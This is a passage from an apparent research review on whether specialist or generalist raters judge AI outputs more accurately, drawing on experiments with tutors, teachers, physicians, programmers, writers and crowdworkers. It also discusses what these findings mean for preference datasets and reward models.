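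Learning brings experts' adaptation level, the reference point for their judgments, close to ideal performance. Larson and Billeter found that expertise made judgments more accurate in high-level competitions and less accurate in low-level ones. Experts also gave systematically harsher ratings than intermediates or novices. Of the experiments in this section, theirs comes closest to showing that specialists can rate worse because of their expertise, since it compares how people with different levels of skill judge others' work.

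The effect on AI feedback would depend on how good the outputs are. In the choice model, β would no longer be the same for all of a specialist's comparisons within her field. Suppose one answer is a point better than another, and a generalist has a β of 1 at every level of quality. A specialist has a β of 2 for strong answers and 0.5 for weak ones. The numbers are invented, but they show how the ranking of the two raters could reverse:

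| Answers being compared | Generalist picks the better one | Specialist picks the better one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two strong answers | 73% | 88% |
| Two weak answers | 73% | 62% |

A developer would then want generalists to compare the outputs of a small or half-trained model, and specialists to compare those of a strong one. As models improve, more of the work would suit specialists. Comparing weak answers would still matter, because a model failing at a hard task can improve only if the raters can tell a bad attempt from a slightly better one.

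Harshness and poor discrimination would affect the data differently. If a specialist takes two points off every answer, her preferences between answers stay the same, so comparison data isn't harmed. Her harshness does matter in grading, especially if she gives the lowest score to everything below a certain standard. A reward model then can't learn which of the weak answers was closest to acceptable.

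The prediction is more convincing for qualities that vary by degree, such as style or depth of argument, than for factual errors. A chemist may see two poor explanations of a reaction as equally bad, while a generalist notices that one is much easier to follow. But if one explanation recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, the chemist will probably notice, even though both are badly written.

### Unexpected and rare errors

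If expertise narrowed attention in general, experts would be more likely than novices to miss things they aren't looking for. Psychologists call this kind of miss inattentional blindness. In the best-known test, people count basketball passes in a video, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons of experts and novices, with 1,153 participants in total, each using a task related to the experts' field.

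Overall, 56 percent of experts and 62 percent of novices missed the unexpected object or event. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times the novices', but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate advantage for experts, no difference, or a small disadvantage. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that a single study would need more than 1,000 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably, but the median sample size was 73.

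Individual results varied widely:

| Task | Unexpected item | Experts who noticed | Less experienced people who noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists search lung scans for nodules | Picture of a gorilla | 4 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Police officers carry out a simulated traffic stop | Pistol on the dashboard | 50 of 75 | 42 of 100 |
| Anesthesiologists watch a simulated operation | Head movements and a leaking catheter | 10 of 31 | 28 of 46 |
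| Nurses treat a simulated patient in shock | Relevant clinical signs | 10 of 21 | 16 of 19 |

The last two rows should worry a developer, because the experts missed things that mattered in their own field. But they are two small studies out of fourteen comparisons, and across the nine in which the unexpected item was relevant to the field, experts and novices did about equally well. Ekelund and colleagues suggest that expertise frees attention only if the main task has become nearly automatic. In the lung-scan study, even the radiologists found an average of only 55 percent of the nodules, so they probably had little attention to spare. By the same reasoning, a physician concentrating on a difficult diagnosis in a chatbot's answer may be no more likely than a generalist to notice that the answer gets the patient's age wrong.

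People can also miss errors because they are rare. When people get feedback on each decision and what they are looking for becomes less common, they tend to report it less readily and miss more cases. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested whether expertise protects against this. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukemia. Twenty-five novices, after a short training, and 21 medical specialists, most of them laboratory technologists, judged whether pictures showed blast cells. Half of the pictures did at first, and later only a fifth. Everyone completed one round with feedback and one without.

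The specialists were right 79.7 percent of the time and the novices 67.7 percent. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blast cells once the cells became rarer, but the specialists' threshold moved less. Without feedback, neither group changed its threshold significantly. The specialists' higher accuracy and smaller shift in threshold are good evidence against a general claim that expertise makes people worse at recognizing patterns.

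The correct labels came from three other specialists, who fully agreed on only 547 of the 748 pictures, so some of the specialists' advantage may reflect shared conventions. Among people who started without feedback, the specialists also leaned toward calling cells normal, even though half were blasts, while the novices did not. This was also the only condition in which the specialists' advantage in telling the cells apart was not statistically significant, though it included just nine specialists and 13 novices. Lyu and colleagues think the specialists may have brought their tendency to call cells normal from workplaces where blast cells are uncommon. An editor or engineer used to careful colleagues could likewise approve too many of a chatbot's answers if nobody tells her how often they are wrong.

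## Experiments in which experts check AI output

Before rating AI output, an expert may see an AI system's verdict on it, such as a suggested grade, label or classification. In several recent experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so they could count how often experts accepted a wrong verdict, rejected a right one or missed an error. Only one of these experiments compared experts with non-experts on the same items. The others show that experts make mistakes, but not that they make more than non-experts would.

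### Tutors who overrode good advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how tutors had praised a student for solving a math problem. Effective praise had to be specific and credit the student's effort, so "good job" was not enough. Two senior tutors had already labeled the responses (inter-rater kappa = 0.76), and a learning scientist had settled their disagreements.

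The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Everyone first completed a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged 20 responses on their own and 80 with a verdict from GPT-4, which sometimes came with written reasons or highlighted phrases. The researchers arranged the items so that GPT-4 was right 80 percent of the time.

The table averages the four versions that included the AI's verdict.

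| | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Non-tutors alone | Non-tutors with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments, all items | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Errors where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

The two groups did about equally well on their own. Across all 100 items, the tutors were right 71.2 percent of the time and the non-tutors 74.7 percent, a statistically significant difference. The non-tutors followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This helped them because the AI was right 80 percent of the time, so someone who accepted every verdict would have beaten both groups.

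If both groups had kept the error rates in the table, the tutors would have been more accurate with an AI that was right less than about 58 percent of the time. The tutors therefore made less use of the AI's good advice, but they were not worse at recognizing good praise.

Even this conclusion is tentative. When Chen and colleagues tested whether AI help benefited non-tutors more than tutors, the difference was not significant. The groups also differed in age, which averaged 22 for tutors and 39 for non-tutors. The lesson on praise may have removed much of the tutors' advantage, as training did for the new essay markers. The task was also hard for everyone. Calling every response effective would have scored 65 percent, only a few points less than either group scored without AI help.

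Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors overrode the AI because they were skeptical of it or confident in their own expertise. The second explanation fits *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on logic problems in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, but additional information about the patient did. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the two partly overlap. The study had no comparison group of people without medical training.

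### The pull of a suggestion

The non-tutors' errors show that AI suggestions also influence people with no special expertise. Two 2025 studies measured this influence in crowdworkers who reviewed "pre-labels," which are labels that an AI has suggested.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, the quotes came from discussions of COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Five people reviewed each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Unaided workers chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 had given. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels chose 81 to 87 percent of them, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. They were no faster than the unaided workers but felt more confident.

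This would mislead a developer who used the reviewed labels to test the model. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones. It was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also made the workers agree more. When the software highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, 38 percent of them were chosen by all five workers, compared with 8 percent without suggestions. The task has no single right answer, so these figures show that the labels moved toward GPT-4's but not that they became less accurate.

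In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The workers caught 82 percent of mistyped figures and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. Another figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 percent of the workers judged it correctly.

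Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of their errors the crowdworkers would have made without one. Some probably came from a lack of knowledge. An accountant who specializes in emissions reports might do much better on the items that crowdworkers found hardest. Neither pre-label study included experts, and Schroeder and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether experts are less prone to anchoring.

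The tutor study gives a partial answer because both groups worked with and without the AI. When the AI was wrong, seeing its verdict raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the non-tutors' by 26. When it was right, seeing its verdict lowered their error rates by 7 and 11.5 points, respectively. The AI thus influenced tutors about a third less than non-tutors, so they were harmed less by its wrong verdicts but also helped less by its correct ones. The house valuation experiments pointed in the same direction. Expertise doesn't seem to increase anchoring, and may reduce it a little.

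### When experts accept a wrong verdict

Experts can also fail to correct a wrong verdict when the evidence against it is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, so the suggested 5 was too harsh. For others, only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also varied whether the grade supposedly came from a colleague or an AI system.

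The teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair grade when the harsh grade was labeled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away when it was labeled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22 percent. In the lenient version, the teachers' grades were further from the fair one, at 1.8 to 1.9 points away, and the label made no significant difference.

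The 22 percent is thus the extra effect of the AI label. Most of the gap was there even when the harsh grade came from a colleague. The experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggested grade caused, because no teacher graded the exercise without seeing a suggested grade.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The paper's data make this uncertain because teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the human one in both versions, although the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

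The experiment included only teachers. The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching experience. The list of correct answers made the fair grade easy to find, so the task required little of the teachers' expertise and mainly tested whether they would overrule a grade. People from other professions might have behaved the same way.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, who had an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug actually worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

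At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Recovery with drug | Recovery without drug | Correct rating | Rating for "high sensitivity" | Rating for "low sensitivity" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | 70% | 20% | 50 | 69.5 | 51.0 |
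| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, the physicians thought the drug worked better for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. In the second, they also thought an ineffective drug worked.

The classification influenced which evidence the physicians saw. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to 89 percent of the "high sensitivity" patients. On average, they left only about three of these 30 patients untreated, so they could learn very little about how many would have recovered without the drug. A rater could have a similar problem if she double-checks only the answers that an automatic grader marks as doubtful, because she would never learn how many errors the grader missed in the others.

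Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of anonymous internet users. But that study did not describe the classification as the work of an AI, and no experiment included both groups, so the results don't show which group a false classification misleads more. The physicians also couldn't use their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the AI may have been sensible with an unfamiliar disease, since physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to. This justifies the treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

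### Noticing an error and acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether experts notice when an AI judge gives a wrong score. Their AI system rates teaching videos for a particular kind of learner. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria before seeing the AI's scores. They then read the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

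The analysis covers 26 planted errors that raters could check against the video, for a total of 312 chances to catch an error. Raters expressed disagreement in 44 percent of these cases, compared with 10 percent of cases in which the AI's score was about right. They caught larger errors more often, expressing disagreement 29 percent of the time when the altered score was two points off and 55 percent when it was four points off.

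The raters rarely changed their own scores, whether or not the AI was right. They revised 21 percent after seeing a planted error and 17 percent after seeing a correct AI score. A developer who collected only the final scores would have missed much of the disagreement.

However, raters are often right to keep their score, as when they have scored a video correctly and the AI's score is false. Only 17 percent of the revisions that followed a planted error moved toward the false score, or about 11 of the 312 cases. The raters' reluctance to revise did more harm when the AI was right and they were wrong. On items without planted errors, their average distance from the reference score fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores.

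Even that improvement may overstate the AI's benefit, because a single researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used references based only on the raters' unaided scores, the improvement shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. The rate of disagreement with planted errors doesn't depend on the reference in the same way, since the researchers knew which scores they had changed.

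The raters had experience in teaching, but not necessarily in biology. In one biology video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI pointed out the mistake, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. No non-experts took the planted-error test, so the 44 percent figure is not evidence that teaching experience either helped or hindered the raters.

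Programmers also miss many errors in their own field. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people who could read Python code, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets some condition, and it is incorrect if it rejects a correct result.

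The programmers recognized 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both, and it was not significantly lower when they were wrong. One program returned the elements that two lists had in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion compared this result with a list that could contain repeats, so for the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it would reject the right answer, a single 1. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent recognized the correct assertion for the same program.

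Part of the problem was that the programmers tended to accept assertions. They would accept about 62 percent of a batch split evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Someone who accepted 62 percent at random would correctly judge about 62 percent of the correct assertions and 38 percent of the incorrect ones. Reading the code improved each figure by only about 11 percentage points. If a programmer approved an assertion from an evenly split batch, there would be only a 59 percent chance that it was correct.

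The programmers also took longer to find errors, spending an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions that they recognized as incorrect and 97 seconds on those they wrongly accepted. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, the programmers were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

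Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill in Python predicted accuracy. This is some evidence against the idea that the most expert programmers are the worst judges, but it gives AI developers no reason to pay more for experience on this task. The study did not include non-programmers, who would have had great difficulty attempting the task.

Telling programmers that AI wrote the code may not make them review it more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. The participants looked longer at sections labeled as AI-generated, by up to 60 percent for complex code, but their eye movements did not suggest a more thorough reading. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find more errors.

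### Knowing about AI and knowing the subject

Understanding AI may not make people harder to mislead. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test with the help of AI. The participants scored about three points higher than people usually do without it, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those with greater AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, judged their own performance less accurately.

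According to Live Science's *The more that people use AI, the more likely they are to*, the published version of the research involved about 500 people, half of whom used ChatGPT. Many of those users accepted an answer after a single prompt. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers had promised them extra pay for assessing themselves accurately, so they had a reason to be careful.

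This finding concerns people who solved problems with AI and then estimated their own scores, so it may not apply to raters who judge someone else's answers. AI literacy is also different from expertise in a subject, since a software engineer may know a great deal about language models and nothing about drug interactions.

The study of Greek teachers provides weak evidence that people who are more familiar with technology defer more to AI. The AI label had a statistically significant effect on harsh grades among teachers who were confident with technology, but not among those who were less confident. The effect was also significant among teachers with postgraduate degrees, but not among those without. Monash Business School presents the technologically confident and highly educated teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues are more cautious in the paper,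 because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if its size barely differs between them.

Attitudes to AI matter too. About half of the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures had answered a survey on AI before the task, and the skeptics among them were more accurate. They let fewer wrong figures pass, although they also rejected more correct ones. Skepticism helped partly because four of the seven suggestions that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong. In the tutor study, where four out of five verdicts were right, the more trusting group did better. Whether trust or skepticism makes someone a better rater depends on how often the AI is right.

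### From known answers to preferences

The five main studies of experts share a feature that most preference data lack, which is a reference answer.

| Study | Experts | Non-experts on the same items? | Source of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained tutors | Yes | Labels from senior tutors and a learning scientist |
| Goulas and colleagues | Schoolteachers | No | A count of the correct answers |
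| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | No | The researchers' alterations and reference scores |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Programmers | No | The logic of the code |
| Vinas and colleagues | Physicians | No | Programmed recovery rates |

Researchers can use a reference answer to count factual mistakes, but not to count ratings that fit users' preferences poorly. The participants also judged one item at a time, whereas raters in a preference comparison choose which of two answers is better overall.

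Overlooking an error doesn't affect a comparison if both answers contain it, but can matter a lot if only one does. Suppose a programmer with the average error rates in Kaufman and colleagues' study must choose between a correct and an incorrect assertion. If she judges each separately and flips a coin when her verdicts match, she will choose the correct one about 61 percent of the time. In the formal models, a rater with that success rate reveals only about a tenth as much about the size of a quality gap as a rater at the peak. Seeing the assertions side by side might help her notice the difference and choose better, but the experiment did not test this.

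The error rates also depend on the outputs. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the tutors' verdicts from GPT-4, both now old models. Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Specialists' knowledge could then matter more, or they could get so used to correct answers that they stop looking for errors.

The part of the tutor study without AI may be the most relevant to ordinary preference data, because people who compare two chatbot answers usually don't see an AI's verdict. In that part, tutors and non-tutors judged praise with about the same accuracy. The tutors did significantly worse than the non-tutors only in versions that showed the AI's verdict.

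## Specialists and generalists rating the same items

Few experiments have specialists and generalists rate the same AI outputs, and most of those lack an answer key like the one in the tutor study. Experiments without a key show how often the groups disagree and how consistent each group is, but deciding which group rated better requires other evidence. Specialists usually do better when raters have to spot a particular feature of a text. When raters only say which text they prefer, generalists' tastes may be closer to those of the system's users.

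### Writers and general readers judge AI prose

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers to imitate the styles of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. Nearly all the writers were students or graduates of Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in the United States. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. In a second condition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

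The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgments, and no writer judged their own passage. In half of the judgments, they chose the better-written passage. In the other half, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style.

The table gives the share of judgments that favored the AI passage.

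| Question | Readers | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which is better written? | MFA-trained | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | MFA-trained | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for the fine-tuned model come from the paper, and those for the other models were calculated from its odds ratios. These ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were because they divide the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one, which squares the odds when there are only two passages to choose from. The paper describes the MFA-trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for writing quality as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing, but it means they picked the human passage about 73 percent of the time.

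When the AI had only instructions, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better written, and no outside fact can settle who was right. The MFA-trained readers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, with a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 compared with 0.08. If kappa is treated as the reliability of a single rater, the standard formula for averaging raters gives a panel of three MFA-trained readers a reliability of about 0.68, which would take about 24 general readers to match.

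A developer who wants to please the public would still do better with the larger panel. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that general readers better represent people who buy books, and they cite a New York Times quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. But general readers agree so little with one another that a model trained on their average preference would disappoint many of them.

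### Fewer stylistic tics or better prose

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) offers an explanation for the MFA-trained readers' change of preference. Fine-tuning may have removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and overly ornate language that these readers relied on to tell AI prose from human prose. If so, their verdict could have changed even if the writing was no better. Although the paper reports on 131 general readers, it has the same 28 writers and 50 authors, so it probably describes the same experiment and does not confirm the result independently.

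Some of the data fit this explanation. An automatic AI detector flagged 97 percent of the passages from models given only instructions, but 3 percent of those from the fine-tuned models. MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose a passage from the instruction-only models the more confidently the detector flagged it, but general readers were not. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for only 16.4 percent of the link between detectability and the MFA-trained readers' choices. Three stylistic features together accounted for about a quarter.

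The rival explanation is that fine-tuning improved the prose, and the general readers' choices support it. They had not penalized detectable AI prose, so removing the signs of AI should not have affected them much. Yet fine-tuning raised the AI's share of their choices by 13 percentage points for writing quality and 29 for style, compared with 31 and 45 among the MFA-trained readers. If the general readers' shift reflects an improvement that anyone could see, removing the signs of AI could explain at most the remaining 18 points for quality and 16 for style. The MFA-trained readers might also have shifted more because they were better at noticing the improvement.

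A cliché is both a flaw in a passage and a clue to who wrote it. A reader who marks prose down for its clichés is judging the writing, and she makes a mistake only if she marks it down further because it seems AI-written. To separate the two explanations, researchers could edit the tics out of the original AI passages and change nothing else. If MFA-trained readers then chose those passages as often as the fine-tuned ones, the tics would account for the reversal.

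The two conditions also differed in that the first used three models and 50 authors, while the second used only GPT-4o and the 30 living authors. All three models are now old, and current models may have fewer or different tics.

The readers' written reasons show that the groups applied different standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow, while the writers gave longer reasons and discussed narrative voice, imagery and sentence structure. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for such sentences. The complaint is fair as a comment on readability, but it would be a poor reason to call the passage unlike Wallace.

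However, the writers did not always follow their own standards. In an interview after the experiment, one said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and might have picked the easier passage over the more original one. A specialist who rates many passages in a row may start to judge as a general reader would, even though the developer is paying for a specialist's judgment.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same chatbot answers

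The MultiPref dataset is closer to ordinary training data than prompts that ask a chatbot to imitate a Nobel laureate. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having four ratings for each pair of answers, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It covers 5,323 prompts and has 227 raters.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the two groups on MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of them. To avoid settling disagreements within a group, Jha concentrated on 2,885 pairs for which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In the other disagreements, one group had called a tie.

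Random differences between raters could produce similar figures even if expertise had no effect. Suppose the experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable, and every rater picks the better answer 66 percent of the time, the worse one 20 percent and a tie 14 percent. Any two raters will agree about half the time, as MultiPref's experts did. When the experts agree with each other and the crowdworkers agree with each other, the two groups will still give different verdicts 22 percent of the time and pick opposite winners 14 percent of the time.

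Real pairs vary in difficulty, which would reduce the disagreement due to chance, so part of the 23.6 percent may well reflect a difference between the groups. Researchers could check by splitting the four raters into two teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If these mixed teams contradict each other as often as the experts and crowdworkers do, expertise is not the cause.

Jha also analyzed MT-Bench, a smaller dataset in which the benchmark's authors and a group of recruited experts rated the same answers. They picked opposite winners in 8.5 percent of 246 comparisons. These two groups of specialists picked opposite winners almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, though on different questions.

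The experts in MultiPref were not clearly more consistent than the crowdworkers either. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other, the crowdworkers agreed among themselves 55 percent of the time. The crowdworkers probably agreed less often on the other pairs, which were harder, so their overall rate may have been close to the experts' 50 percent.

The difference may be small partly because so much of the disagreement is about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters diverged on about 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs. They examined a sample of these pairs and judged that answer length played a part in 38 percent of the sampled cases, formatting in 20 percent and an unclear request in 20 percent. Factual mistakes and other errors, which specialist knowledge helps a rater notice, played a part in only 14 percent.

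Jha found that switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by less than three percentage points, too little to reorder the six models in the dataset. Jha estimated an 86 percent chance that the switch would change at least one position in a ranking of ten models whose win rates spanned the same range. Either group may therefore be enough for a developer choosing the best of a few clearly different models.

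Three language models that Jha used as judges agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. This could mean that the experts applied a different standard or that they were less consistent, which would lower their agreement with any judge. Jha suggests that the models might have learned crowdworkers' preferences from their training data but has not tested this. The models were also unreliable judges, since each chose a different answer on at least 23 percent of the pairs when the two answers swapped places.

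### Reward models trained on each group's labels

A more direct test would train one reward model on specialists' labels and another on generalists' labels for the same pairs, then compare the results. No published study seems to have done this. Jha conjectures that the groups' disagreements would carry over into reward models, but tests only how they affect rankings and how accurate language models appear to be as judges.

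MultiPref contains the data for such an experiment, but several teams have used it to train models for other purposes. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose method learns how strong each preference is, picked one of the four labels for each pair at random, which mixed the experts' labels with the crowdworkers'. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the majority verdicts and another on all the individual labels. Neither model was noticeably less decisive on pairs where the raters disagreed than on pairs where they agreed. If experts and crowdworkers want different things, a reward model trained in either way will therefore tend to favor one group's preference instead of reflecting the disagreement.

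*RE-PO* (2025) comes closer because it estimates how reliable each of the 227 raters is while it trains the language model. It found a large group of reliable raters and a smaller group whose labels it gave less weight. Comparing the reliability estimates for the experts and the crowdworkers would help but not settle who rated better, because methods of this kind infer reliability partly from how well a rater's choices fit everyone else's. An expert can be given less weight for correctly spotting an error that the other three raters miss.

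The missing experiment, a comparison of reward models trained on specialists' and generalists' labels, would need test items whose correct verdicts came from neither group. Otherwise each model would probably do best on labels from the group that supplied its training data, and the result would depend on which group labeled the test items.

### Summaries on which only the experts' scores separated the systems

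Specialists have a much clearer advantage in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that the two groups' average scores were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.006 and 0.072.

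Each crowdworker's scores correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they were responding to something in common. Part of it was the article, which accounted for 11 to 16 percent of the variation in their average scores. The system that wrote the summary accounted for only about 1 percent, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18 to 34 percent for the experts.

A developer would have learned almost nothing from the crowdworkers about which system was best. The usual checks would not have revealed the problem. For coherence, the five crowdworkers' average rating had a reliability of 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.79 for the three experts' average.

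It is unclear why the crowdworkers scored this way. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) notes that the crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score changed with the criterion. The crowdworkers may have scored each summary on a general impression and repeated that score for all four criteria. But Narayanan found that their overall scores correlated at only 0.068 with the experts' overall scores, so a shared general impression cannot be the whole explanation. Summary length does not explain the scores either.

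The procedure also gave the experts an advantage. They scored the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's earlier scores in the second, while the crowdworkers scored them once and alone. In the first round, the experts agreed slightly less than the crowdworkers, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.49, but their alpha rose to 0.71 in the second. Discussion or a second look may have corrected mistakes, or the experts may just have moved toward one another. Either could have made the differences between systems clearer, although it probably did not create them.

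Narayanan concludes that the groups are not interchangeable, but does not claim that the experts were right. Still, scores that do not depend on the system are useless for comparing systems. Similarly, according to Narayanan, a 2021 machine translation study by Freitag and colleagues found that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, and that some automatic metrics matched the professionals better than the crowdworkers did. The professionals marked individual errors while the crowdworkers gave direct scores, so the rating method may explain part of the difference.

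Narayanan tested a language model as a judge on SummEval, and its scores agreed far more with the experts' than with the crowdworkers', unlike those of the judges on MultiPref. The model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average scores and at no more than 0.08 with the crowdworkers'. Whether an automatic judge "agrees with humans" can therefore depend on which group of raters it is compared with, even when both groups scored the same texts.

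### Political scientists and crowdworkers classify texts

Raters often disagree because the instructions or the text are unclear, and expertise may then make little difference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy or contains negative campaigning. The three researchers, PhD students trained in political science, each labeled 100 texts per study. Thirteen language models labeled the same texts, and 165 crowdworkers each labeled 20 texts from one study. All raters followed the same written rules, known as a codebook.

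The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than recent language models did, on both easy and difficult tasks. The researchers' agreement with one another (alpha) averaged 0.61 on the seven tasks where they agreed most and 0.28 on the other seven. When they judged whether a text used emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02, no better than chance.

The texts that split the researchers also tended to split the language models and the crowdworkers. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, disagreement among the models, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.5, averaged 0.075 for texts on which the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 for the others. Trained coders therefore probably have the greatest advantage on texts with a clear answer. On ambiguous texts, an expert's label may be one of several reasonable readings.

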